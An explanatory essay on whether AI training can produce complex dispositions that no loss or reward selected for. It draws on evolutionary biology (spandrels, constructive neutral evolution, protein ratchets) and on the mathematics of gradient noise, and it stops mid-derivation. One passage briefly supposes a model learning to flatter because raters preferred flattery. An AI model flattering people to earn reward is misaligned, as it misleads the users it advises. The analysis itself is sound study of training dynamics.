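# Can AI training produce complex dispositions that no objective selected for?

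## What would count as a disposition that nothing selected?

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour directly. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model scores better on some measure. The finished model has many dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arose in training. For example, it may apologise often, refuse some requests or favour a turn of phrase. The usual explanation for such a tendency is that training strengthened it because it improved the score. Biologists have long explained the features of organisms in a similar way, by the advantage for which natural selection favoured them (an adaptationist explanation). Some biologists now argue that elaborate cell machinery can also build up without any such advantage, through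 a process they call constructive neutral evolution. The question is whether AI training can produce complex dispositions in a comparable way.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values, its weights. Large language models have billions of them. Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

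θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples instead. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but varies from batch to batch. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices) therefore end with different weights.

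Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, and the loss is low when it gives a high probability to the one that follows. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response without a text to imitate, a program or another model gives the response a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

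One common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used it with eight responses to each prompt. GRPO scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the differences are zero and the prompt has no effect on the weights. Each score applies to the whole response, so if a correct answer to a sum earns an above-average reward, the greeting before it also becomes more likely.

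### "Selection of" and "selection for"

The philosopher Elliott Sober devised a distinction for cases like that greeting, between selection *of* and selection *for*. He illustrated it with a toy in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having four platforms with holes that are wider on the higher platforms. Balls of several sizes start on the top platform. When somebody shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and all the smallest balls happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls' colour doesn't affect whether they fit through the holes.

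Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms with it have higher average fitness than those without it, for whatever reason. Sober was answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that anything could settle which of two inseparable traits natural selection favours, since nature has no mind to choose between them and there are no general laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replied that causes settle which trait is favoured. Fodor had granted that the sorting toy's mechanism makes it sort by one property and not the other, and Sober saw no reason why mechanisms in the wild could not do the same.

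For a neural network the sorting mechanism is there to read in the training code. Let T be some measurable trait, say the probability that a chatbot opens its reply with a compliment. A small step of gradient descent changes T by approximately

ΔT ≈ −α ∇T · ∇L

The right-hand side is positive whenever the weight changes that lower the loss also raise T. This is selection of T, but the formula doesn't show whether the compliments themselves lowered the loss. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the compliments while holding the rest of the reply fixed, and check whether the loss or reward changes. This is easy when the trait is a phrase that the experimenter can delete, but much harder when it is something like caution, which affects everything a model writes.

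### Spandrels

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, by the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979), is the classic account of traits that come along with others. It opens with St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two of these arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space, which the paper calls a spandrel (pendentive is the more exact term). Mosaicists filled each of the four spaces with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water to represent a biblical river. Any dome set on four arches creates these spaces, and the artists used them, though the design fits so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the spaces to hold it.

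Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often treated a trait's present use as the reason it evolved, though present use is poor evidence of origin. The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* may have helped the animal to stand up, but in their view probably shrank as a side effect of growth patterns that enlarged the head and hind limbs. They also complained that adaptationist stories were too easy to replace. One researcher had put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests and found that the resident males attacked it, and their own mates, less as the season went on. He explained the attacks as a defence against being cuckolded, which is pointless once the eggs are laid, but did not test whether the birds had got used to the dummy. When a second team found no such behaviour in a related species, it proposed a new adaptive story to cover both results. Gould later stressed in *The Pattern of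 Life's History* that the paper criticised the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

The same temptation exists with AI models, since a little ingenuity will usually find some way in which a habit could have earned reward.

### Four origins of a trait

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot's arithmetic, and the chatbot afterward writes more formally. The formal tone could have arisen in four ways.

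The grading program may have selected for the formal tone by giving formal answers higher marks, perhaps because it could read them more reliably. This could have happened without anyone intending it. Or the tone may be a by-product of rewarding step-by-step working, which the model had learned from textbooks to write in formal prose. In that case, chatty working would have scored as well.

Optimiser bias is a systematic effect of the training algorithm rather than the task's loss or reward. For example, many versions of reinforcement learning cap the ratio by which a response's probability can change in one update. The probability of a common wording can then rise by more, in absolute terms, than that of a rare one. If formal wordings were already common, the cap could favour them even if the reward did not depend on tone. Finally, drift is change caused by chance in sampling. Formal answers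 in the early batches might by chance have been correct more often, and a run with another seed might have made the chatbot less formal.

An equation from work on the mathematics shared by evolution and machine learning keeps these influences apart. *Direct From Darwin* (2026), a paper deriving training algorithms from evolutionary theory, credits it to Frank, who set it out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025). Any change in the weights is the sum

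Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where f is the force (in gradient descent, the downhill slope of the loss), M is a metric that scales the force differently in different directions, b is a bias and ξ is noise. Traits selected for and by-products both enter through f, which is why they are so hard to tell apart. Drift enters through ξ. Optimiser bias enters most plainly through b, which is where weight decay belongs, a rule that steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. But developers choose M as well when they choose a training algorithm, so the line between the task's influence and the optimiser's is less clean than the equation makes it look.

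A pretrained model has already learned many traits from human writing, including formality, flattery, caution and the ability to play a villain. A tendency that appears during reinforcement learning may be one of these traits becoming more frequent. It could have lowered the loss in pretraining, when the task was to predict text in which people behave that way, but have no effect on the later reward. Anyone who claims that training did or did not select for a trait therefore has to specify which stage of training they mean.

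### What "objective" means

Whether a trait counts as unselected also depends on what "objective" means. It can mean what the developers intended. Suppose they wanted honest advice, but the people rating the answers preferred flattery, so the model learned to flatter. In this sense, no objective selected for flattery. The answer to the title question is then an easy yes, but it shows only that developers do not always measure what they want.

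Alternatively, the objective is the loss or reward actually computed during training. On this reading, training selected for the flattery because flattery raised the score. A disposition could still arise unselected as a by-product or through optimiser bias or drift, but only evidence can show how much these produce.

A broader usage counts the optimiser's biases as part of the objective. In plain gradient descent, for example, weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, so one could fairly call the loss plus the penalty the real objective. Traits that come from optimiser bias then count as selected, which leaves only by-products and drift as unselected. But if every regular effect of the algorithm counts as part of its objective, hardly any systematic result of training could count as unselected, and the claim that objectives explain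 dispositions loses most of its content.

For that reason "objective" means the computed loss or reward throughout, and optimiser bias appears under its own name.

By-products alone justify a modest yes on this definition. It is much less obvious whether optimiser bias and drift can produce anything *complex*. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, distinguishes structural complexity, which is how many and how varied the parts are, from search complexity, which is how long a blind search would take to find the thing. Guessing a particular 23-letter phrase at random, at one attempt a second, would take about 10²⁵ years, while a search that keeps each correct letter needs around ten minutes. Pure chance therefore can't plausibly explain a finely tuned ability built from nothing, though it could explain a tangle of parts with no particular design. Arthur notes that search complexity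 also depends on the starting point, since the last letter is easy to find when the other 22 are already in place. Pretraining has likewise done most of the search before later training begins, so a small chance push could bring out an elaborate behaviour that pretraining had assembled.

### Does gradient descent select anything?

This vocabulary comes from evolution, and it may not fit AI training. *Optimisation*, an online essay on selective and predictive processes, lists gradient descent on Atari games as an example of selection, alongside bacteria that develop antibiotic resistance. A commenter objected that gradient descent changes a single network, with no pool of candidates, no accepting or rejecting, and no competition.

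Some conditions for selection are easy to meet. Selection does not have to eliminate anything, as Luque shows with a computer game in which blue balls make two copies of themselves each generation and red balls make one. Blue takes over the screen although no ball dies, and there is still selection for colour and none for size. Selection does not require a population either. Arthur argues that a single system can undergo cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. His examples include neural networks. Random variation is the harder condition to meet in AI training, because gradient descent calculates its next step instead of trying out random changes.

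A mathematical result closes most of that gap. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed about the simplest evolutionary procedure for a network. Each step adds a small random number, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², to every weight of a single network and calculates the change in loss, ΔU. If the loss has not risen, the mutation is kept. If it has risen, the mutation is kept with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise the old weights are restored. The procedure then repeats.

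Random mutations point uphill as often as downhill. The procedure keeps all the downhill ones and discards some of the uphill ones, more of them where the slope is steep, and the imbalance moves the network down the slope. In the limit of very small mutations the weights obey

dθ/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U + random noise

where U is the loss. Averaged over many runs from the same start, the noise cancels and what remains is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the rule is strict and no mutation that raises the loss survives, the average movement is again straight downhill, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The proof holds for any network architecture, and simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the match for mutations of finite size. It does not extend to every evolutionary method. Schemes in which populations of networks exchange information,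 or in which the wiring itself mutates, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) describes how natural selection moves a population along a gradient of the fitness landscape. So "selection" is a reasonable word for the average push that the loss exerts on a network, as long as it isn't taken to imply a population of competing networks.

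The equivalence is weakest where the loss is flat, and these places matter most for unselected change. A flat direction is a way of changing the weights that leaves the average loss or expected reward unchanged. The mutation procedure rejects no changes along such a direction, so the weights drift. Gradient descent without noise does not move along it at all.

Hoy and colleagues measured a contrast of this kind in a language model with four billion weights. They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that Qiu, Gan and colleagues first applied to all the weights of billion-parameter language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). Evolution strategies score a set of randomly altered copies of the model (30 in this experiment) and shift the original by an average of the alterations, weighted by reward. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that, in three different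 tasks, the copies did worse than the original for nearly all of training, while the original kept improving.

On an arithmetic puzzle the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy, 75.1% for evolution strategies after 100 rounds and 74.5% for GRPO. Over four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. Nearly all of that distance matched the formula for a random walk, as if about 96% of the directions open to the model were flat. This drift also affected performance outside the training tasks. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while under GRPO it rose slightly. Hoy and colleagues' theory treats GRPO as gradient descent without noise. Real training has noise from random batches and sampled responses, but that noise does not affect every weight equally, and the comparison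 does not show how far it can move a network along flat directions.

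## How does evolution build complex machinery without favouring it?

A random walk like the one Hoy and colleagues measured can carry weights a long way, but it does not tend to produce anything intricate. Biologists faced the same difficulty with cells. Mutations that make no difference to survival can spread by chance, yet most biologists regarded natural selection as the only process that could add complexity systematically. Stoltzfus (1999), in *On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution*, proposed another. In his scheme, the direction comes from cells having capacities they do not need, from the harm a mutation does depending on what else is in the cell, and from some mutations being more likely than others, rather than from chance itself. Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010), in *Irremediable complexity?*, compared the process to a ratchet and its products to "runaway bureaucracy".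 Complexity here has Arthur's structural sense, but also includes the interactions between parts that a system needs to work.

*Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, is an extreme case. Many genes in its mitochondria (the compartments that supply a cell with energy) don't encode working proteins as they stand. The cell copies these genes into RNA, then corrects the copies by inserting or deleting the RNA letter U at over 3,000 places. This takes about 70 proteins and more than 1,000 small guide RNAs. The resulting proteins work no better than those that other species make without editing.

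### How a fungus came to need a protein

The theory is easiest to follow in a smaller case, from the bread mould *Neurospora*. Some of its mitochondrial genes contain introns, stretches that the cell has to cut out of the RNA copy before it can use the rest. Originally these introns folded into a shape that let them cut themselves out, and some still do. Others come out only when a protein called CYT-18 binds to them. CYT-18's ordinary function is to attach an amino acid to the small RNA that carries it to the ribosomes, where the cell makes proteins.

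*The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025) describes two rival histories of this arrangement. In the conventional one, a mutation broke an intron, and selection later favoured a change in CYT-18 that repaired the fault. Gray and colleagues found this implausible because a broken intron is harmful, so selection should have removed it. Even if it had spread, the fungus would have had to survive until a repair evolved.

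Stoltzfus put the repair before the fault. In some species CYT-18 plays no part in splicing but still binds to intron structures, which suggests that the binding is older than the need for it. The history would then run as follows:

1. CYT-18 happens to bind an intron that can still cut itself out, and the binding makes no difference.
2. A mutation damages the intron so that it can no longer hold its shape alone. CYT-18 already holds it in shape, so the fungus comes to no harm.
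3. Since the mutation does no harm, selection does not remove it. It could die out by chance, but in this case it spreads by chance through the whole population.
4. Any later mutation that stops CYT-18 from binding now leaves the intron stuck in the RNA. Selection removes such mutations, so the binding has become essential.
5. CYT-18 masks further damage to this intron and to others like it, and the dependence deepens.

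The fungus ends up splicing its RNA no better than it did at the start. A biologist who studied only the modern fungus would find the binding indispensable, and might well conclude that selection had favoured it from the beginning.

### The five ingredients

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) breaks the process into five ingredients, including drift and purifying selection, which Stoltzfus had left implicit.

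Excess capacity is a part or interaction that is not needed now but would mask the harm of some future change. In *Neurospora*, CYT-18 was useful all along, but its accidental binding to the intron was excess capacity. A spare copy of a gene is another example. Excess capacity is probably common, because cells are crowded and molecules are sticky. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit cite estimates that up to a fifth of the interactions between human proteins may have no effect on fitness.

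Because of the excess capacity, a mutation's effect depends on the organism's other genes, a dependence geneticists call epistasis. The mutation that broke the intron was harmless in a fungus that had CYT-18 but would have been harmful in one without it.

Genetic drift then spreads the mutation. In any finite population some individuals leave more offspring through luck, and their mutations spread with them. Palazzo and Kejiou (2022), in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, give the condition, due to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, under which luck outweighs selection:

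|s| < 1/Nₑ

Here s is the proportion by which the mutation raises or lowers the average number of offspring, and Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed at random with one another. For humans Nₑ is about 10,000, so a mutation that reduces offspring by less than one in 10,000 behaves as if it were harmless. "Neutral" in this theory therefore includes slightly harmful changes, and more of them count as neutral in small populations. Bacteria, whose populations are often enormous, tend to have more streamlined machinery than animals and plants.

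Biased variation means that some kinds of mutation arise more often than others. Far more mutations can spoil an intron's fold than restore it, so most of the changes that can spread by drift increase the need for CYT-18.

The last condition is purifying selection, which removes harmful changes. Once the intron depends on CYT-18, purifying selection preserves the binding. In this theory, selection therefore plays a large part in maintaining complexity, although it did not favour that complexity when it arose. This does not establish whether a neural network in training meets all five conditions.

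### Why drift needs a ratchet

A little arithmetic shows how much rests on the bias. Suppose that changes which add a dependency become established at a rate u, and changes which remove one at a rate v. After a time t the expected net gain is

(u − v)t

If nothing favours either direction, u equals v and the expected gain is zero. Some lineages still become more complex and others simpler by chance, although a lineage with no dependencies left to lose can only gain them. Complexity grows systematically only if u is larger than v.

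The usual argument that dependence is more likely to grow than to reverse rests on counting mutations. To free the intron from CYT-18, a mutation must largely undo the original damage, whereas many mutations could damage this intron further or make another one dependent. Some evidence from other organisms supports this argument. *From Bad to Good*, a study of how harmful mutations can become beneficial, cites an estimate that about 12 other mutations could compensate for each harmful one. In one virus, about 70% of recoveries from a harmful mutation came from a compensating change elsewhere, and the rest came from exact reversal. Selection drove those recoveries, so they are evidence only of how many routes exist, and a reversal rate of 30% suggests that dependence can be undone quite often.

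The bias need not favour complexity. Where removals are more likely than additions, the same reasoning predicts that systems will get simpler even if simplicity has no advantage, which Stoltzfus has called reductive neutral evolution. Anyone who invokes the ratchet therefore has to show whether additions or removals are more likely in the case at hand.

The biochemist Dave Speijer objected that constructive neutral evolution only restates, in a complicated way, the known fact that neutral mutations can drift through populations. Doolittle, Lukeš and colleagues replied in *Comment on "Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role…"* (2011), and Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit have since replied too. They agree that it is not a new evolutionary force. They class it as a predictable result of mutation, migration, selection and drift when a system has excess capacity and a bias towards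 additions, much as runaway sexual selection is a predictable result of ordinary selection under particular conditions. This seems right, since the theory predicts a trend that drift alone does not.

A commentary in The Evolution and Medicine Review on Gray and colleagues' paper argued that extra mechanism always imposes some burden, so selection will eventually remove it. By Kimura's condition, whether this happens depends on whether the burden is smaller than 1/Nₑ. It also depends on whether the machinery can still be removed safely. Once the introns rely on CYT-18's binding, for example, selection cannot discard it in small steps.

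Numbers of this kind are mostly missing. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list the burden of excess capacity as an open question and describe the theory as largely verbal and qualitative. Stoltzfus introduced the theory with four cases. Two of them, RNA editing in parasites like *Trypanosoma* and the scrambled genes of ciliates (single-celled organisms that reassemble their genes from shuffled pieces), rest more on logical argument than on evidence. The third, the spliceosome, is the large complex that cuts introns out of most genes in animals, plants and fungi, and it has better support. The introns it removes descend from ones that spliced themselves, and some of its proteins stabilise RNA structures that have decayed. The most direct experiments have been on the fourth case, the division of labour between duplicated genes.

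### Telling neutral from adaptive complexity

The simplest way to test whether selection favoured a complex feature is to compare it with simpler versions in related species. If both do the same job equally well, the extra parts may have brought no advantage. For example, yeast mitochondria make a handful of proteins using a ribosome (the structure that builds proteins) with 73 subunits, while trypanosome mitochondria make a similarly small set using one with 126. This suggests that the extra subunits brought no advantage, but it cannot rule out a benefit that nobody has thought to measure. Such comparisons are also weaker evidence for very old features, which may have arisen without any advantage and become useful later.

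Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues regard reconstructing ancestral proteins as the gold standard. Researchers infer an extinct protein's sequence from its living descendants, synthesise the gene, put it into a living cell and test what the protein can do. If the simpler ancestor already did everything the complex version does, a new function doesn't explain the added complexity.

In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues studied a pump that moves protons across membranes to acidify compartments inside the cell. The pump has a rotating ring of proteins. In animals the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi it also contains a third, Vma11, and modern yeast needs all three. Vma11 arose at least 800 million years ago, when the gene for the ancestor of Vma3 and Vma11 duplicated.

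The team inferred the ancestral proteins from 139 living relatives and put them into yeast that lacked parts of the ring. Without those parts, yeast cannot grow in a medium rich in calcium chloride. The protein from before the duplication restored growth when either Vma3 or Vma11 was missing, and partly restored it when both were. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it supported growth in yeast that had none of the three modern proteins, so the ancient two-part ring could do the job of the three-part ring. Each protein from after the duplication could replace only its own modern descendant.

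To find out why, Finnigan and colleagues fused proteins together so that each had to sit in a fixed position in the ring. The ancestor worked on either side of Vma16. After the duplication, each copy lost the ability to form certain contacts with its neighbours, so one worked only on one side of Vma16 and the other only on the opposite side. The team then introduced historical mutations into the ancestor one at a time. One mutation from the Vma11 line abolished the ancestor's ability to act as Vma3, and one from the Vma3 line greatly reduced its ability to act as Vma11. Two small losses were therefore enough to make a third component necessary.

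Finnigan and colleagues acknowledged that specialisation might have improved fitness, though they found no sign of a new function for Vma11. Later imaging showed that the ring has more subunits than they had assumed, but this does not change the account of how the third component became indispensable. The split may also recur easily, since *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other similar duplications in separate lineages.

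Reconstructing ancestral proteins can also reveal added complexity that was useful as soon as it appeared, as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. Its ancestors were single proteins that joined first into pairs and then into the present groups of four. The reconstructions that Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe suggest that pairing may have been neutral. The step from two to four, however, immediately produced cooperativity, in which binding oxygen at one site makes the other sites bind it more readily. Cooperativity helps blood load oxygen in the lungs and release it elsewhere, so selection could have favoured this step from the start.

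### Dependence between duplicated genes

The reconstructions concern events that happened once, long ago. In *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication*, Després, Dubé and colleagues (2024) asked how many mutations could create such a dependence. They used Fcy1, a yeast enzyme that works only as a pair of identical copies (a homodimer). Fcy1 converts cytosine to uracil, and some yeast strains have no other way to get uracil. It also makes an antifungal drug toxic, so the drug kills cells with a working enzyme.

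The team first used the drug to collect versions of Fcy1 disabled by a single amino acid change. They then mated the cells, so that each offspring carried two different broken versions, and grew the offspring on cytosine without uracil. A cell could grow only if its two broken proteins made a working enzyme together, and the researchers found 207 such pairs.

The structure of one such pair shows how this is possible. A homodimer of Fcy1 has two active sites, where the reaction takes place. One mutation destroys the active site of the protein that carries it, while the other blocks the site on the partner protein but leaves its own intact. Two copies of either mutant therefore form an inactive enzyme. When the two different mutants join, both defects fall on the same active site, and the other site works normally. The cell now needs both genes, because either one alone can make only inactive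 enzymes.

For this to have happened neutrally, the mixed enzyme must also be nearly as good as the original. Of the 34 pairs the team tested, 6 let yeast grow as well as it does with a single normal gene, and 17 did when the medium contained 50% more cytosine. Most pairs therefore reduced growth under the original conditions. The researchers also used strong selection to find the working pairs, so the experiment shows that suitable mutations are plentiful, but not that drift would assemble them in nature. Chou, Houghton and colleagues (2024), in *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition*, point out that the gene for Fcy1 has duplicated several times in yeasts without producing a compulsory mixed pair in any known lineage.

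One likely reason is that a spare gene often breaks beyond use before its partner comes to depend on it. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* describes an experiment in which bacteria with either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein went through rounds of mutation and selection. The second copy relaxed selection and let more mutations accumulate, as the theory of excess capacity requires. But harmful mutations seem to have soon inactivated one of the copies, leaving the cell with a single working gene.

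*Mutational biases favor complexity increases in protein interaction networks after gene duplication* (Cisneros, Nielly-Thibault and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to estimate the direction of the bias. Immediately after a homodimer's gene duplicates, the two identical products pair at random. Half of the pairs are mixed (heterodimers), and a quarter are homodimers of each copy. The researchers took 104 real protein structures, calculated how every possible single amino acid change would affect folding and binding, and let such mutations accumulate until 200 had become established. Selection acted only on the proteins' total activity, regardless of which pairs they formed.

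For 66 of the 104 structures, heterodimers on average came to make up more than 70% of the pairs, while homodimers did so for only one. This happened because a slight excess of mutations did less harm to heterodimers than to homodimers, and the effect added up over many steps. But the bias weakened when mutations could also change how much of each protein the cell made, and it could disappear or reverse if homodimers were more active than heterodimers. The simulations provide quantitative support that most accounts of constructive neutral evolution lack, and show how easily other influences can offset a small bias.

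### A ratchet made of oily surfaces

Proteins can also become locked together without duplication. In 2020 a team that included Georg Hochberg and Joseph Thornton described one way this happens, which they called a hydrophobic ratchet. Hydrophobic (water-repelling) amino acids are harmful on a protein's exposed surface because they make the protein unstable or prone to clump. If two proteins happen to stick together, water no longer reaches the surface between them, and mutations to hydrophobic amino acids there become harmless. Such mutations are common, so they accumulate. The proteins then cannot separate without exposing a hydrophobic patch, so purifying selection keeps them together even if the pairing never did anything useful.

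The team tested this on reconstructed ancestors of steroid hormone receptors, the proteins through which hormones such as oestrogen act. One contact surface had lasted for hundreds of millions of years without detectably contributing to function, yet exposing it to water made the protein unstable. Most of the hundreds of protein families in a database showed signs of the same process. Hochberg noted in the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Molecular time travel* (2020) that the process also makes complexes with important functions harder to lose than they would otherwise be.

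A later analysis, *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, confirmed that the ratchet shapes the surfaces where identical proteins meet. It found that in many complexes of identical proteins, assembly probably adds nothing to the biochemical function, yet selection has conserved most of these surfaces to some degree. Both can be true because selection can preserve an assembly that it never favoured.

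### Could behaviour evolve this way?

Nearly all of this work concerns molecules. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit argue that the behaviour of whole animals could become more complex by the same route. Their main example is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees. In one species, workers bow to the queen beside a newly built cell and she taps them on the head. They tremble, dash in and out, and fill the cell with food, and one of them lays an egg for the queen to eat. The queen lays her own egg only after this. In other species the workers dart at the queen and retreat, or freeze as if hypnotised. The gestures vary widely between species even though the task is the same, and queens placed among workers of another species often still lay.

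On their account, the ritual began with workers touching the queen with their antennae to tell her that the cells were ready, which gave her a strong drive to lay. Later, a mutation made workers dart at her as well. Bees usually dart in aggression, so this alone might have started a fight. But the touch had already made the queen ignore other stimuli, so the darting did no harm and could spread by drift. Other gestures could then spread for the same reason.

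This is a verbal model, as Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit acknowledge, and it is looser than the molecular cases. Purifying selection would preserve the touch of the antennae, since the darting would be dangerous without it, but not the darting itself, which the colony could lose without harm. The ritual therefore grows only if gestures are easier to gain than to lose. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit argue that only a reversal of the original mutation would remove the darting, but a behaviour that depends on many genes might be quite easy to disable.

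Their example of burying beetles fits the theory more closely. These beetles raise their larvae on a carcass and feed them partly digested flesh. The ancestral larvae could probably feed themselves. If fluid from the parents' mouths happened to soften the carcass, mutations that weakened the larvae's jaws or digestion would have done little harm. Those mutations could then have spread, leaving the larvae dependent on their parents. In one species, most larvae now die without the parents' fluids even when experimenters give them liquefied carrion. Experiments have also found more genetic variation in beetle populations with parental care, and much of it disappeared quickly when researchers removed the care. This would be expected if care masks harmful mutations, but it does not show that the dependence first arose by drift.

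Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit also cite Ord and Garcia-Porta, who compared species to test explanations for 13 features of animal signals, including the length of frog calls, the number of head bobs in lizard displays and the number of different waxy chemicals on the bodies of ants. For each feature, they compared several models based on ecology or social life with a single neutral model, in which species resemble each other according to how closely they are related. The neutral model ranked first for seven features, second for four and third for two. These results count against the particular adaptive explanations tested, but they are much weaker evidence for a ratchet, because differences between species can follow ancestry without having built up towards greater complexity. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit add six cases from other studies, such as the calls of barn swallows and the facial colours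 of lemurs, but they chose cases in which the neutral explanation had done better, so these cannot show how common the pattern is.

Harm to fitness is a more serious obstacle for behaviour than for molecules. A protein that sticks to a piece of RNA uses almost no extra energy, whereas an animal that dances uses time and energy and may attract predators. Truly neutral variants may therefore be rare. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit reply that behaviour involves so many genes and so many interactions between individuals that there are far more opportunities for one change to mask another, and that a display could build up through many mutations of small effect. Each small change is more likely to spread by drift because it does little harm. But the harms add up, and once the whole display reduces fitness too much for drift to maintain it, selection will favour any mutation that shortens it.

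## Where does noise push a network once the loss is flat?

Gradient descent without noise does not move along flat directions, but real training is noisy and does. This movement is the closest equivalent in training to the spread of neutral mutations. But in the cases that researchers have worked out exactly, much of it is an optimiser bias rather than drift, because the noise, though it averages to zero, combines with the finite step size to push the network steadily in a predictable direction.

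### Surfaces of equally good weights

Suppose a network has D weights and must give the right number for each of n training examples. Each example imposes one equation on the weights. Li, Wang and Arora explain in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) that if these equations are independent, the weights that satisfy all of them form a smooth surface with D − n dimensions. With a million weights and 10,000 such examples, the surface of perfect solutions would have 990,000 dimensions.

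This count does not apply to pretraining large language models, which train on far more words than they have weights and cannot predict every word exactly. They still have flat directions because networks contain redundant weights. For example, many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive signals unchanged and blocks negative ones. Doubling every weight into such a unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's outputs the same.

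An output-preserving direction is a flat direction along which the outputs on the training data also stay the same. Moving along one may change nothing on any input, as with the doubling and halving, or it may change the outputs on new inputs, where an unselected disposition could appear. Other directions are flat only on average, because the loss rises on some examples and falls equally on others. Similarly, reinforcement learning has reward-neutral directions, along which behaviour changes but expected reward does not.

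### Two weights whose product is one

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied about the simplest network that has a curve of equally good solutions. It multiplies its input x by a weight a and the result by a weight b, and its task is to return x unchanged. The training targets contain errors: each one is x + ε, where ε is fresh random noise with an average of zero. The loss on one example is

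ℓ = (x + ε − abx)²

The average loss is lowest at every point on the curve ab = 1. For example, it is the same at a = 2, b = 0.5 as at a = b = 1.

On the curve the prediction error is just ε, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

a_new = a + 2ηεx · b

b_new = b + 2ηεx · a

The step points in the direction (b, a), while the curve runs in the direction (a, −b). These directions are at right angles, since ba − ab = 0. No single example pushes the network along the curve, and one might expect it to jitter about one spot. But squaring both lines and subtracting gives

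a_new² − b_new² = (a² − b²)(1 − 4η²ε²x²)

The noise enters this formula only as a square, so positive and negative errors have the same effect. For example, when a = 2, b = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the weights become 2.01 and 0.54 if εx is 1, or 1.99 and 0.46 if εx is −1. In both cases, the difference between their squares falls from 3.75 to 3.7485. The same formula holds away from the curve, with the whole prediction error in place of ε, so the steps that pull the product back towards 1 also reduce the difference slightly.

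If x and ε each have a variance of 1, the imbalance shrinks by an average fraction of 4η² per step, so at η = 0.01 it halves in about 1,700 steps. Consistent with this, the weights in Arditi and colleagues' runs moved quickly onto the curve, then slowly along it until both were 1 or both were −1, depending on where they had started.

The push comes from the finite size of the steps. Infinitely small steps would follow a curved path on which a² − b² stays constant. A real step is straight, so it leaves that path, on the side where the two weights are closer in size. Noise is also necessary, because without it the gradient is zero once the loss is flat, and the network stops moving.

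Mathematicians call the average part of a random process its "drift", which is nearly the opposite of what biologists mean by the word. This motion is not drift in the biologists' sense, because chance affects its speed but hardly its direction. The motion also makes bias and noise harder to separate in Frank's equation, because the noise term averages to zero at any one step on the curve, but its effects add up to a bias over many steps.

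### The entropic loss

A general formula predicts the direction of the push without following individual steps. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. If the weights θ moved continuously downhill for a time η, they would end at approximately

θ − ηg + (η²/2)Hg

The last term is there because the slope changes along the way. A step of gradient descent ignores that change and goes to θ − ηg. Continuous descent can end at the same point if we change the loss slightly. Adding a small term ηR to the loss moves the endpoint by −η²∇R, which cancels the last term if ∇R = ½Hg. This holds for R = ¼‖g‖², a quarter of the squared length of the gradient.

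SGD takes each step on the loss of one random batch. Applying the correction to each batch and averaging over batches gives what Arditi and colleagues, following earlier work by Ziyin and colleagues, call the entropic loss:

F(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4) E‖∇L_batch(θ)‖²

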